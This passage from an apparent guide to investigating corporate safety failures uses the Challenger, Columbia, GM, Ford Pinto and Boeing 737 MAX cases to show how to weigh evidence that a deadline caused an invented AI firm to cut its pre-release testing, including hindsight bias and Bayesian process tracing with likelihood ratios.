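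Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior at Marshall, testified that he had decided not to take the matter to the next level of management. The launch director, the manager of the shuttle programme and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Marshall's director, William Lucas, did hear at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F, and he saw the company's signed recommendation to go ahead. Reinartz and his deputy had both been on an earlier call that day, but the deputy came away thinking Thiokol wanted a delay, while Reinartz thought it was only raising questions. An investigator should therefore ask each participant what they understood, as well as what people said.

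The Commission concluded that the officials who made the final decision would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. It blamed Thiokol's managers for reversing themselves, at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks over time, apparently because they "got away with it last time". According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission believed that managers there and at Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. That wording also covers managers who did not know of the danger and so could not have set it aside.

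### Vaughan's reading of the archive

Like many readers, the sociologist Diane Vaughan at first thought that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. "This appeared to be a typical case of misconduct," she recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She changed her mind after years of studying more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 official interviews, as she explains in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004).

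The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on NASA's charts for the boosters. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. NASA's engineers had to decide whether the risks remaining after their safety work were acceptable, so they used the phrase as part of following the procedure. A waiver was also part of the procedure, a signed document that allowed an exception after an extra review, and Vaughan concluded that Mulloy had not simply ignored the launch constraint. She also found that fifteen working engineers took part in the teleconference, but the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch.

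Vaughan's explanation is the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept a warning sign as normal because it did no harm before. Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, engineers treated the damage as a possible danger, analysed it and decided the joint still had a safety margin. The next flight came back safely, which made similar damage easier to accept. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and pointed to a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. In April 1985 a ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Marshall blamed the pressure it had used to check that joint for leaks, raised the pressure and kept flying.

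According to Vaughan, nobody stopped this process partly because each decision became a precedent for the next. Tight budgets and schedules had also made compromise seem normal to engineers and managers. And doubts disappeared as information moved up the organisation, a problem she calls structural secrecy. A pre-flight review began with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments, but by the top level it had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes.

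Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes the rival explanation, the "amoral calculator" model, as the most widely accepted account of corporate crime. In this model, managers break a rule when they expect the gain to outweigh the penalty. If NASA's managers had calculated this way, we would expect them to have rated the danger higher in private than in official documents, and to have hidden it from people who might object. If they had normalised the danger, their private and official views should match, and they should have been willing to delay launches for other reasons.

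The years before 1986 mostly fit Vaughan's account. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written the analyses that accepted earlier damage. Engineers on the boosters had once won a two-month delay, and NASA had already postponed Challenger's launch three times. But Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint, and he testified that he had told people, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the managers of the shuttle programme, who apparently never learned of this one. So Marshall did not follow every rule, even if Mulloy's waivers were proper.

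Two of Vaughan's corrections are weaker than they look. She complains that the Commission misreported a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, as calling the joint's design "unacceptable", when Ray had said that making "no change" was unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the joint's history reports his wording correctly. Vaughan also argues that "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's memo was a routine category, which NASA applied to more than 700 parts. That may explain the word, but it doesn't explain why Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight.

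Vaughan's critics object mostly to how her account treats blame. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, argues that following rules is no excuse when people's lives are at stake. He cites Vaughan's own evidence that top officials had deliberately weakened NASA's internal safety system, and objects that nobody told the crew about the O-rings. He also repeats Feynman's comparison with a bridge. If a beam cracks a third of the way through, the engineers can't claim a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack. Boisjoly complained to Vaughan, "You make us sound like puppets."

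Managers can believe that a cracked beam is safe and still deserve blame for believing it, so Vaughan's account is compatible with much of Allinson's. Vaughan's is less convincing for the night of the teleconference, when specialists told the managers directly that past experience no longer applied. On either account, the O-ring damage was a known safety problem, but the two differ over whether the managers who accepted it thought it was likely to kill anyone.

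### General Motors

At General Motors (GM), different people knew different parts of a deadly problem for years before anybody put them together. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars turned too easily. While the car was moving, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position, which shut off the engine and power steering and disabled the airbags. GM began to recall the cars in February 2014, and its board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long.

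Valukas's report found that Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, had approved it in 2002 although it took less force to turn than GM's specification required. When drivers complained that their cars had stalled, engineers investigated in 2004 and 2005 and classed the fault as a customer convenience issue. They reasoned that a driver could still steer and brake, and they didn't realise that the airbags would fail. Committees considered several repairs and rejected them, partly because of the cost. Meanwhile, other employees were investigating crashes in which the airbags had not inflated, and didn't know that the switch could be the cause.

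A Wisconsin state trooper linked the ignition switch to the airbag problem in a 2007 crash report. GM had a copy, but its investigators did not act on it. DeGiorgio had also approved a stiffer switch in 2006 without changing the part number. Investigators later noticed that newer cars did not seem to have the airbag problem, but they could not explain why, because GM's records listed the same switch for older and newer cars. In 2013, an expert working for a family suing GM took the switches apart and found the difference.

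The label "convenience" did a lot of harm because complaints filed under it went to people who had no reason to hurry. Valukas also described a culture in which committees passed responsibility to one another. Managers used the term "GM nod" for everybody in a meeting agreeing to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. At a firm like this, a gap in the written record is weak evidence that nobody knew about a problem.

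Valukas found no evidence that any employee had explicitly traded safety against cost. GM was paying for his work, but his account of the early years explains the delay better than a cover-up would. The later years look worse, because GM admitted in a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors that some of its staff had known by about the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, and that the company had not told its regulator until February 2014. An accuser could therefore say that GM "knew" in 2005 only by combining what separate departments knew, but by 2012 identifiable people knew the whole problem. A list of who received each document helps to find the date by which particular people knew, and the same check applies to the signals that OpenAI missed between May and July 2026.

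### The Ford Pinto memo

An investigator can also misread a genuine document. In the popular story, Ford calculated that paying compensation for burn deaths would be cheaper than fixing the fuel tank of the Pinto, a small car it began selling in 1970. Scholars have repeated this story. Even Vaughan, who read NASA's papers carefully, cites the Ford documents as evidence that executives weighed the cost of a redesign against the loss of life.

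The story rests on a cost-benefit table that two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, prepared in 1973. They estimated that a change costing $11 per vehicle would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires a year:

- Benefit: 180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 = about $49.5 million
- Cost: 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = about $137 million

In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz examined the table. Ford had sent it to the federal road safety regulator to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's American sales of cars and light trucks by all manufacturers. The table wasn't specific to the Pinto and didn't cover rear-end collisions, which had made the car's fuel tank notorious. The $200,000 for a life came from the regulator's own figures. Ford wrote the table about three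 years after the Pinto went on sale, so it can't show what anyone was thinking when designing the car.

Schwartz did not conclude that Ford was innocent. The better evidence comes from Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company, a suit brought by a boy who was badly burned in 1972 when another car hit a stalled Pinto from behind. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages in 1978, which the judge cut to $3.5 million, and a California appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981. The court's opinion describes Ford's own crash tests, in which a moving barrier hit prototypes from behind at 21 miles an hour, drove the fuel tank forward and punctured it. Several improvements would have cost less than $10 per car. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run crash testing, testified that Ford's top managers knew about the tank and the cheap repairs when they went ahead with production.

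The evidence that the schedule was to blame is weaker. The court called the Pinto a "rush project", in which Ford settled the styling before much of the engineering, and the styling limited where the tank could go. But Copp testified that managers left out the repairs to save money, and a document from April 1971 recommended delaying a protective device for the tank until 1976 to save $20.9 million. So Grimshaw supports the claim that Ford knew about a danger and accepted it to save money, but only suggests that the rush contributed.

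### Hindsight bias

Investigators know what happened, which makes the early warnings look clearer than they were. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. On average, people who weren't told the result gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning and the Gurkhas 21 per cent. People told that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57 per cent, and people told that the Gurkhas had won put the chance of a Gurkha victory at 38 per cent.

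In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. Their estimates were still too high, so an investigator can't remove the bias just by deciding to be fair. The bias also affects judgements of blame. In a 1995 study by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24 per cent of people judging in advance thought a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those told that a flood had happened, 57 per cent thought the city was negligent for not paying.

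Vaughan argues that hindsight affected the Rogers Commission's choice of evidence as well as its conclusions. The investigators knew that a booster had failed, so they asked for the booster charts and did not see that the charts for other parts used the same language. Commission members also searched the documents by keyword, which separated each warning from what people had written before and after it.

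The best practical protection against hindsight is to reconstruct every warning that managers had on the day of the decision, including those that came to nothing. On 27 January 1986 NASA's managers were also worrying about frozen drains, crosswinds that had already stopped one launch attempt, and a storm around the ships due to recover the boosters. An official who had approved the 1983 waiver testified that the boosters were "probably one of the least worrisome things we had". A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes, because losing a booster at sea was expensive. These other concerns help explain why the O-rings did not get more attention.

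It may also make the decision look worse. An investigator should ask how many of the 700 other parts with the same rating had repeatedly come back from flights damaged, were under a launch constraint, and had a team working on a new design. If very few met all three conditions, the O-rings already stood out at the time.

At the invented firm, the investigator could ask for the list of open safety warnings as of 31 May. Suppose it has forty entries, five with the highest rating. If the firm had dealt with four of those five and released the model with only the network test unfinished, it would need to explain the exception. If it routinely launched with several such warnings open and nearly all were false alarms, the network warning may have looked like another. The investigator could also give the list to a specialist who doesn't know what happened next and ask which of the forty should have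 stopped the launch.

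## Showing that the launch date was the reason

Even if the specialist says that the network warning should have stopped the launch, that doesn't explain why the firm went ahead. That reason is usually the hardest of the four elements to prove. Engineers write down hazards as part of their job, but few people write down that they skipped a check to meet a launch date, and some may not admit it even to themselves. Most firms have deadlines, including those that finish all their tests, so a deadline alone is weak evidence of why a firm made a particular decision.

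The launch date was a reason for limiting safety work, though not necessarily the only one, if the firm would have done more of that work with a launch a month later. If the chief executive would then have agreed to the extra three weeks, the date was a reason even if she also thought the risk was small, but if she would have refused anyway because she thought the remaining attacks were pointless, it was not a reason, however often she mentioned it. Researchers can compare many decisions made near a deadline, as they have with drug approvals, but an investigator of a single launch has to look in the records for signs that the date influenced the decision.

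### Traces of a deadline

The clearest trace is a written refusal that names the date. Without one, an investigator can look for several others.

The order of events also matters. Suppose the invented firm cut its network test on 20 May, after it had announced the launch. That order fits the accusation. If the firm had cut the test in February, before anyone had chosen a launch date, the investigator would need another explanation.

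Managers' answers to objections can also help show whether the launch date was the reason. If the head of testing complains that sixty attacks are too few, a manager might reply that the other 140 are near-copies of the first sixty, which addresses her objection and is something an expert can check. Replying that the company has already invited the press would not address it. Many real answers mix both kinds of reply, as Lawrence Mulloy's seem to have done on the night before the Challenger launch.

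A bonus for launching by a certain date gives someone a motive to cut testing short, but the same bonus may have applied to launches where nobody skipped anything. The bonus is stronger evidence if the person who stood to receive it also approved the shorter test.

Finally, a firm may postpone repairing a known fault until a later release it had already planned. This can be good engineering, since a hurried repair may cause new faults and a combined update needs only one round of testing. The investigator should find out how long a separate repair would have taken and whether anyone assessed the risk of waiting before choosing the later release.

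### Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) examines schedule pressure at length, partly because NASA staff had told investigators, unprompted, about a launch date more than a year away.

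NASA planned to launch Node 2, a section that would complete the American core of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and if NASA missed the date, it risked losing political support for expanding the station. The target was realistic when managers adopted it in 2001, but by late summer 2002 delays had used up most of the margin, and NASA needed to launch ten flights in less than sixteen months. Each month the shuttle and station managers briefed the head of NASA, and typically more than half of their slides dealt with the days of margin left before Node 2. Headquarters also sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch date.

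The board asked whether the pressure had been excessive. Its chairman, Harold Gehman, said that every manager had denied any schedule pressure and every ordinary worker had reported a lot of it, according to Cowing's *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (2003). The board's investigators examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*, and the board decided that the weight of the evidence supported the workers.

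One of the managers' own charts, from December 2002, listed the ways the station programme had made up lost days, which included reducing some tests at Kennedy Space Center. This is strong evidence that the date changed some checks, because the managers presented the reduced testing as a way to save time. But those were tests of station hardware and had nothing to do with foam. The screen saver is weaker evidence. Steven Wallace, a member of the board, said in remarks published by SpaceRef that one might even ask what was wrong with it. He thought there was a line between raising morale and applying "another subtle form of pressure".

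In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a chunk of foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches came off the same part of the tank and hit a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended calling this an "in-flight anomaly", which meant staff had to solve the problem or show it was harmless before the next launch. NASA had used that classification for every earlier loss of foam from that spot that it knew about. This time managers only assigned an "action" to find the cause, with a deadline of 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

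This sequence fits the accusation well, since managers relaxed their usual practice just when a delay threatened the Node 2 date. But they had another reason to hurry, because the next shuttle also had to bring home a station crew before they passed an agreed limit of 180 days in orbit. NASA had also stopped treating foam as a serious danger long before it chose the Node 2 date. In 1992 it launched a shuttle with a foam anomaly still unresolved, and after a flight in 1997 it flew nine more missions while trying to fix another foam problem, so even the stricter label might not have stopped the next launch. The board cites Vaughan's normalisation of deviance to explain how NASA came to accept the foam.

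The dispute over photographs is harder to interpret. The day after Columbia's launch, analysts saw the strike on film and asked for military pictures of the wing in orbit. Four days later, engineers assessing the damage made two more requests. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, stopped the military's preparations within 90 minutes of a colleague's call to start them. She had asked several managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they had said no, but she never asked the engineers analysing the strike.

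According to notes the board obtained, Ham also said nothing could be done about any damage and the programme did not want to spend the resources. She and other managers expected the pictures to be poor, although none of them had the security clearance to know what the military could produce. Ham did raise the schedule, because turning the shuttle for the pictures would interrupt its science experiments. But she meant Columbia's timetable in orbit, not the date in 2004, and an investigator who searched the notes for "schedule" could easily confuse the two.

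The link with Node 2 is less direct. If foam was dangerous, NASA would have to delay the next shuttle, which Ham was also helping to manage, and that could delay Node 2. On 21 January she e-mailed her boss that the argument NASA had used to keep flying after the October strike "was lousy then and still is". The board concluded that she had turned her attention from Columbia to later launches. Her e-mails support this, but they don't show whether the later launches made her less willing to investigate or whether she had moved on because she already thought Columbia was safe.

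The board's claims about causation vary in strength. It opens its chapter on decisions by saying that the need to stay on schedule helped to defeat the engineers' concerns. It concludes more cautiously that the Node 2 date influenced many decisions before the flight and "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes. Its formal finding, that the pressure "may have begun to influence" decisions, is weaker still. So the board established that there was pressure and that the date affected some of NASA's work, but it treated the effect on the foam decisions as only a possibility.

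### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) has a chapter on production pressure. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen official interviews.

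They found plenty of evidence of pressure. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, had countdown clocks put in the room where its senior managers met. He called them "an excitement generator", but accepted that they were also about keeping to the schedule. After the first flight in January 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options in appreciation of his work. The award could have influenced his earlier decisions only if he had expected it, so an investigator would need to know when he first heard of it.

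In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives, the employees who check its designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Of the respondents, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures are alarming because the representatives were supposed to act for the regulator. But the survey counted people rather than decisions, so it can't show whether any of them approved a design they would otherwise have rejected. The representatives also worked on other Boeing aircraft, and pressure can be about cost as well as time. Employees with a complaint may have been more likely to respond. The survey would be more useful if an investigator could ask respondents which approvals they had in mind and then read the files.

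The committee sometimes blames the schedule when its evidence points to another motive. It lists synthetic airspeed, a backup calculation of the aircraft's speed, among the features that Boeing left out because of its focus on costs and the production schedule. But in 2013 a Boeing technical pilot objected that this feature would threaten the company's goal of letting pilots of older 737s switch to the new plane without simulator training. An engineer later said that managers had rejected it over cost and training. Leverkuhn testified that managers sometimes turned down changes because of the schedule, but he had not heard of this proposal until newspapers reported it. As with the Pinto, the evidence points more strongly to cost than to the schedule.

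The clearest written complaint about the schedule concerns flight simulators. In April 2018 a Boeing employee wrote that the schedule "simply did not permit for any corrective actions to be taken", and that he had objected to the plan from the start. His complaint is specific and dates from the time of the events, but it is about training equipment and came more than a year after the FAA had certified the aircraft. Boeing replied in January 2020 that its MAX simulators were working effectively and that the messages came from early in their service life. That may well be true, but it doesn't address whether the schedule left time for corrections in 2018.

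Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, warned more directly about haste. In June 2018 Boeing was raising production from 47 aircraft a month to 52, and 38 unfinished aircraft stood outside the factory, partly because suppliers could not keep up. Pierson e-mailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, that the workers were exhausted and that schedule pressure was causing mistakes. He wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said that the military would have halted production over such problems. By his account, Campbell answered, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early in August.

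The e-mail proves that Campbell received a serious warning before the crashes, and Boeing's later decision to keep increasing production is on record. The account of the meeting is less certain because the remark about profit comes from Pierson's memory. Pierson was worried about how Boeing assembled the aircraft, while investigators of the crashes focused on the design of MCAS and on pilots' training. The sensor that failed on the Lion Air flight was a replacement that a repair shop in Florida had set wrongly. Boeing called any link between Pierson's concerns and the crashes unfounded. His evidence therefore supports the claim that Boeing put production ahead of a safety warning much better than the claim that this caused the crashes.

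Boeing postponed repairing the AOA Disagree alert, which was meant to tell pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. The FAA had certified the alert as a standard feature. In 2017, a few months after deliveries began, Boeing's engineers found that the software had tied it to an optional display, so it did not work on about 80 per cent of the fleet, as Business Jet Traveler reports in its account of the committee's findings. Boeing decided to wait for a software update planned for 2020, and did not tell airlines or the FAA about the problem until after the Lion Air crash. It then brought the repair forward.

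Boeing said that its experts had reviewed the fault and found that the missing alert did not affect safety, and that senior leaders had not known about the review. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA also rated the fault as low risk. The alert might have given the Lion Air pilots a useful clue, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that the Ethiopian crew correctly diagnosed the problem without it and still crashed. The record therefore proves that Boeing knew about the fault and chose a convenient time to repair it. To show that Boeing was protecting its delivery schedule, an investigator would need evidence that someone considered an earlier repair and rejected it because of the deliveries.

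### The same record in Congress and in court

The committee concluded that Boeing had concealed important information about MCAS. Some of the most quoted evidence came from Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, who dealt with the FAA over pilot training. In November 2016 he discovered in a simulator that MCAS worked at lower speeds than he had told the FAA. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a deferred prosecution agreement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

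Prosecutors then charged Forkner with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. The judge dismissed two counts before the trial, and in March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth, Texas, acquitted him of the other four.

The acquittal doesn't contradict the committee, because the jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that Forkner had schemed to defraud airlines, while a congressional report can draw conclusions about a whole company without meeting a standard of proof. The acquittal also doesn't show that the FAA knew everything it should have. Boeing's admission was part of a deal to avoid a trial, so it isn't independent confirmation of what Forkner did. Anyone who cites his message should mention both the word "unknowingly" and the verdict.

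The criminal case against Boeing itself never went to trial. In 2024 the Department of Justice said the company had broken the 2021 agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms, and in May 2025 the two sides made a non-prosecution agreement instead. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant. Boeing also had to admit to conspiring to obstruct the FAA, according to Flying's *Judge Approves DOJ’s Motion to Drop Case Against Boeing*.

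O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal did not hold Boeing properly accountable, as FlightGlobal reported, but ruled that his concerns were not a sufficient legal reason to refuse. On 31 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, upheld the dismissal, so Boeing was not convicted. A conviction would not have settled whether the schedule had affected the aircraft's safety, because the charge was that Boeing had deceived its regulator.

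### From pressure to a decision

Countdown clocks, bonuses, surveys and complaints about the pace of work can show that there was pressure. To show that the pressure changed a particular decision, an investigator should be able to answer these questions:

- Which test, repair or delay did the firm give up, and who made that decision?
- Did the plan change after the firm had set the date, and what technical reason did anyone give at the time?
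- Did the person who decided mention the date, and did they mean the launch or some other timetable?
- How had the firm handled the same problem when no deadline was near?
- Would cost, habit or a sincere belief that the risk was small explain the decision equally well?
- Could staff have finished the work if the firm had moved the date, and is there any sign that it would then have let them?

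## Weighing conflicting accounts and documents

An investigator who puts these questions to executives and testers and checks the files will usually find conflicting answers. For example, the chief executive may remember that everyone was happy with the shorter test, while a tester remembers an argument, and the e-mails fit either account. Process tracing is a way to decide between such accounts. The investigator takes a causal claim about one case, lists the rival explanations, and asks what evidence each would have left if it were true. Political scientists use the method to explain wars, reforms and other events that they can't rerun as experiments.

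### Van Evera's four tests

In the 1990s the political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four kinds of test, which differ in what an investigator learns when an explanation passes or fails. At the invented firm, an investigator would test whether the team stopped after sixty of its two hundred planned attacks because of the 1 June launch.

Failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, but passing does little to confirm it. The order of events is a hoop test for the accusation that a firm put its release date ahead of safety. The accusation fails if the firm cut the plan before choosing the date, but a later cut is only weak evidence for it, because everybody knew the date by then.

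Finding a smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, but failing to find one only slightly weakens it. An example is a written refusal in which an executive cites the launch date. Few executives write one, so an investigator who finds none has not cleared the firm.

A countdown clock like Boeing's is only weak evidence that a firm cuts tests to meet its dates. Such a firm may be a little more likely to put one up, but plenty of careful firms have them too.

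A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others. Suppose that on 31 May a fault in the payment system delays the launch by a month. If the testers then run the other 140 attacks, they had almost certainly stopped because of the date. If they have the staff and computers to run them but don't, the date was not the reason. Investigators rarely get evidence this strong and usually have to combine several weaker items.

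Most real evidence falls somewhere between these types. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the categories and directly estimate how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over another, because this is always a matter of degree.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The political scientist Andrew Bennett did much of the early work of connecting process tracing with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Tasha Fairfield, also a political scientist, and Andrew Charman, a physicist, turned the idea into a step-by-step procedure. Its central formula is:

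posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In symbols, with D for "the date was a reason", S for "staff judged the shorter test sufficient" and E for a new piece of evidence:

P(D | E) / P(S | E) = P(D) / P(S) × P(E | D) / P(E | S)

P means "the probability of", and the upright bar means "given". The prior odds, P(D) / P(S), are how many times more probable D is than S before the investigator considers E. The likelihood ratio, P(E | D) / P(E | S), is how many times more probable E is if D is true than if S is true. The posterior odds are the odds of D against S after the investigator considers E, and they become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence. If D and S are the only possibilities, odds of 4:1 mean that D has a probability of 4/5, or 80 per cent.

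A ratio above 1 favours D, a ratio below 1 favours S, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. Evidence that fits D well can count against it if it fits S even better. To estimate the ratio, Fairfield and Charman recommend imagining a world in which D is true, asking how surprising the evidence would be, and then doing the same for S. An investigator who writes down these estimates before opening the files is also somewhat protected against hindsight bias.

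The explanations must be defined so that they exclude each other. As before, D means that the firm would have run more attacks if the launch had been later. S means that it would have stopped at sixty anyway because staff thought that was enough. Explanations can share causes and still be distinct. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, gives the example of a faulty engine, where a dirty spark plug combined with a clogged fuel line is a different explanation from either fault alone.

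### A worked example

Suppose the investigator begins with even odds, 1:1, and then obtains four pieces of evidence. All the probabilities below are invented.

The first piece of evidence is an e-mail of 26 May in which an executive reminds the head of testing that the launch is on 1 June and asks her to finish by the 31st. The investigator estimates a 40 per cent chance of finding such an e-mail if the launch date was the reason for the short test. If staff were already satisfied with a short test, executives would have had little need to chase them but might still have sent a reminder, so the investigator puts the chance at 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.40 / 0.10 = 4. The e-mail is a weak smoking gun because finding it raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, while a full search that found no such e-mail would have lowered them only to 2:3 (a ratio of 0.60 / 0.90).

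Next, three testers say in anonymous interviews that the team wanted to continue and stopped because of the launch. The investigator estimates a 60 per cent chance that each tester would say this if it were true, and a 30 per cent chance if the team's leaders had honestly judged the test sufficient and the tester disagreed. Each interview therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the three accounts are independent, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the odds rise to 32:1.

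The company then denies that it ever puts a launch date ahead of safety. It would almost certainly issue this denial if it were true (95 per cent), and very probably if it were false (90 per cent). The likelihood ratio is about 0.95, which slightly lowers the odds that the denial is false, to about 30:1.

Finally, in September the firm postpones its next model by five weeks to finish a similar test, without any outside pressure. A firm that had sincerely judged the May test sufficient would be fairly likely to do this (50 per cent), and one that had cut the test for the launch would be less likely to (20 per cent), although it may have learned from that decision. The ratio is 0.4, so the odds that the firm cut the May test for the launch fall to about 12:1, or 92 per cent.

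Suppose the investigator then learns that none of the three testers saw the decision, and that all of them were repeating what one colleague had told them. After the first interview, the investigator would expect the other two testers to give the same account whether or not the colleague was right, so each of their interviews has a likelihood ratio of 1. The combined ratio for the three interviews is 2 instead of 8.

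| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds with three independent witnesses | Odds with one colleague's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| E-mail about the date | 4 | 4:1 | 4:1 |
| Three interviews | 8 if independent, 2 if not | 32:1 | 8:1 |
| Company denial | 0.95 | 30:1 | 7.6:1 |
| Later delay | 0.4 | 12:1 | 3:1 |

The final probability drops from 92 to 75 per cent. Even 2 may be generous, since the colleague could have been guessing too.

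Fairfield and Charman prefer to express likelihood ratios in decibels. The weight of a piece of evidence is ten times the base-10 logarithm of its ratio, so an investigator can add weights instead of multiplying ratios. If the witnesses are independent, the weights in the example add up to roughly 6 + 9 − 0.2 − 4, or 11 decibels. Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, for decisive evidence, so the case against the firm is far from decisive even at a probability of 92 per cent.

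### Witnesses who share a source

Two accounts can be connected even if the witnesses have never met. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an informant who tells a researcher a story in December that a newspaper had printed in May. The article seems to confirm his account, but he may have read the story there.

Fairfield and Charman faced a similar problem in a real case, a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield argued that the president had publicly challenged the right-wing opposition to act on its complaints about inequality, and that the opposition had given in to avoid losing votes. A finance ministry official and the former president both told her this. Their accounts may not have been independent, because members of a government discuss such things and tend to arrive at a shared version, so Fairfield and Charman counted the two interviews as a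 single item worth 10 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 10.

Most witnesses at an AI company will give partly dependent accounts, because they work together and read the same internal messages. At the invented firm, the true ratio for the three interviews would then lie between 2 and 8. The investigator should ask each tester when they first heard that the launch was the reason, and from whom. If two of them make the same mistake, such as giving the same wrong day for a meeting, they probably have the same source. The investigator also has to count the people who disagreed. The accounts of three testers who blame the launch are much weaker evidence if another ten people were in the room and remember no argument.

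### Witnesses with something to gain

An interview proves only that a person said something, so the investigator should weigh the fact that this witness, in this position, made this statement. Fairfield and Charman illustrate this with an imaginary pension reform. An adviser to the president says that Congress agreed to negotiate after the president appealed to the public. If that is what happened, the adviser has little reason to hide it. But if the president's chief of staff had really bribed members of Congress, the adviser might well tell the same story. The statement is some evidence for the adviser's account, but its strength depends on how readily he would lie to cover up a bribe.

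At the invented firm, suppose a tester with nothing to gain would blame the launch 60 per cent of the time if it was the reason and 10 per cent of the time if it was not, which gives her statement a ratio of 6. A colleague who is suing the firm might blame the launch 90 per cent and 45 per cent of the time in the same two cases, a ratio of 2. The lawsuit makes his testimony weaker, but it would be worthless only if he were equally likely to make the accusation either way. Most people with a grudge still find a true accusation easier to make than a false one. If he also says that the chief executive refused an extension at a meeting on 27 May, he would be taking a risk by inventing it, because other people who were there could contradict him.

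Insiders can have motives to defend a company as well as to accuse it. A former employee who has joined a rival may gain customers or recruits by criticising the old firm, but one who still owns its shares may lose money. Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to risk his OpenAI equity is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong. Staff can also play down a problem out of loyalty to colleagues or to the company's mission. A loyal manager who admits that the launch date mattered is therefore a better witness than a known critic who says the same.

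An insider's account is harder to attribute to a grievance if it was written before the grievance arose. David Lochridge wrote his inspection report on OceanGate's submersible before the company dismissed him, so anger about the dismissal can't explain what he wrote. His later court filings are easier to discount, except where they repeat the report.

People seldom invent things that damage themselves, so a statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. For the same reason, American courts admit some hearsay from unavailable witnesses that a reasonable person would have said only if it were true. In the Columbia inquiry, both managers and workers had reasons to shift blame when they testified about schedule pressure. The managers' own chart, which listed reduced testing as a way to save time, is more reliable because they wrote it before the accident, when they had no blame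 to avoid. Investigators should still ask what a speaker got in return for an admission, as with Boeing's deal with prosecutors.

### What a company denial is worth

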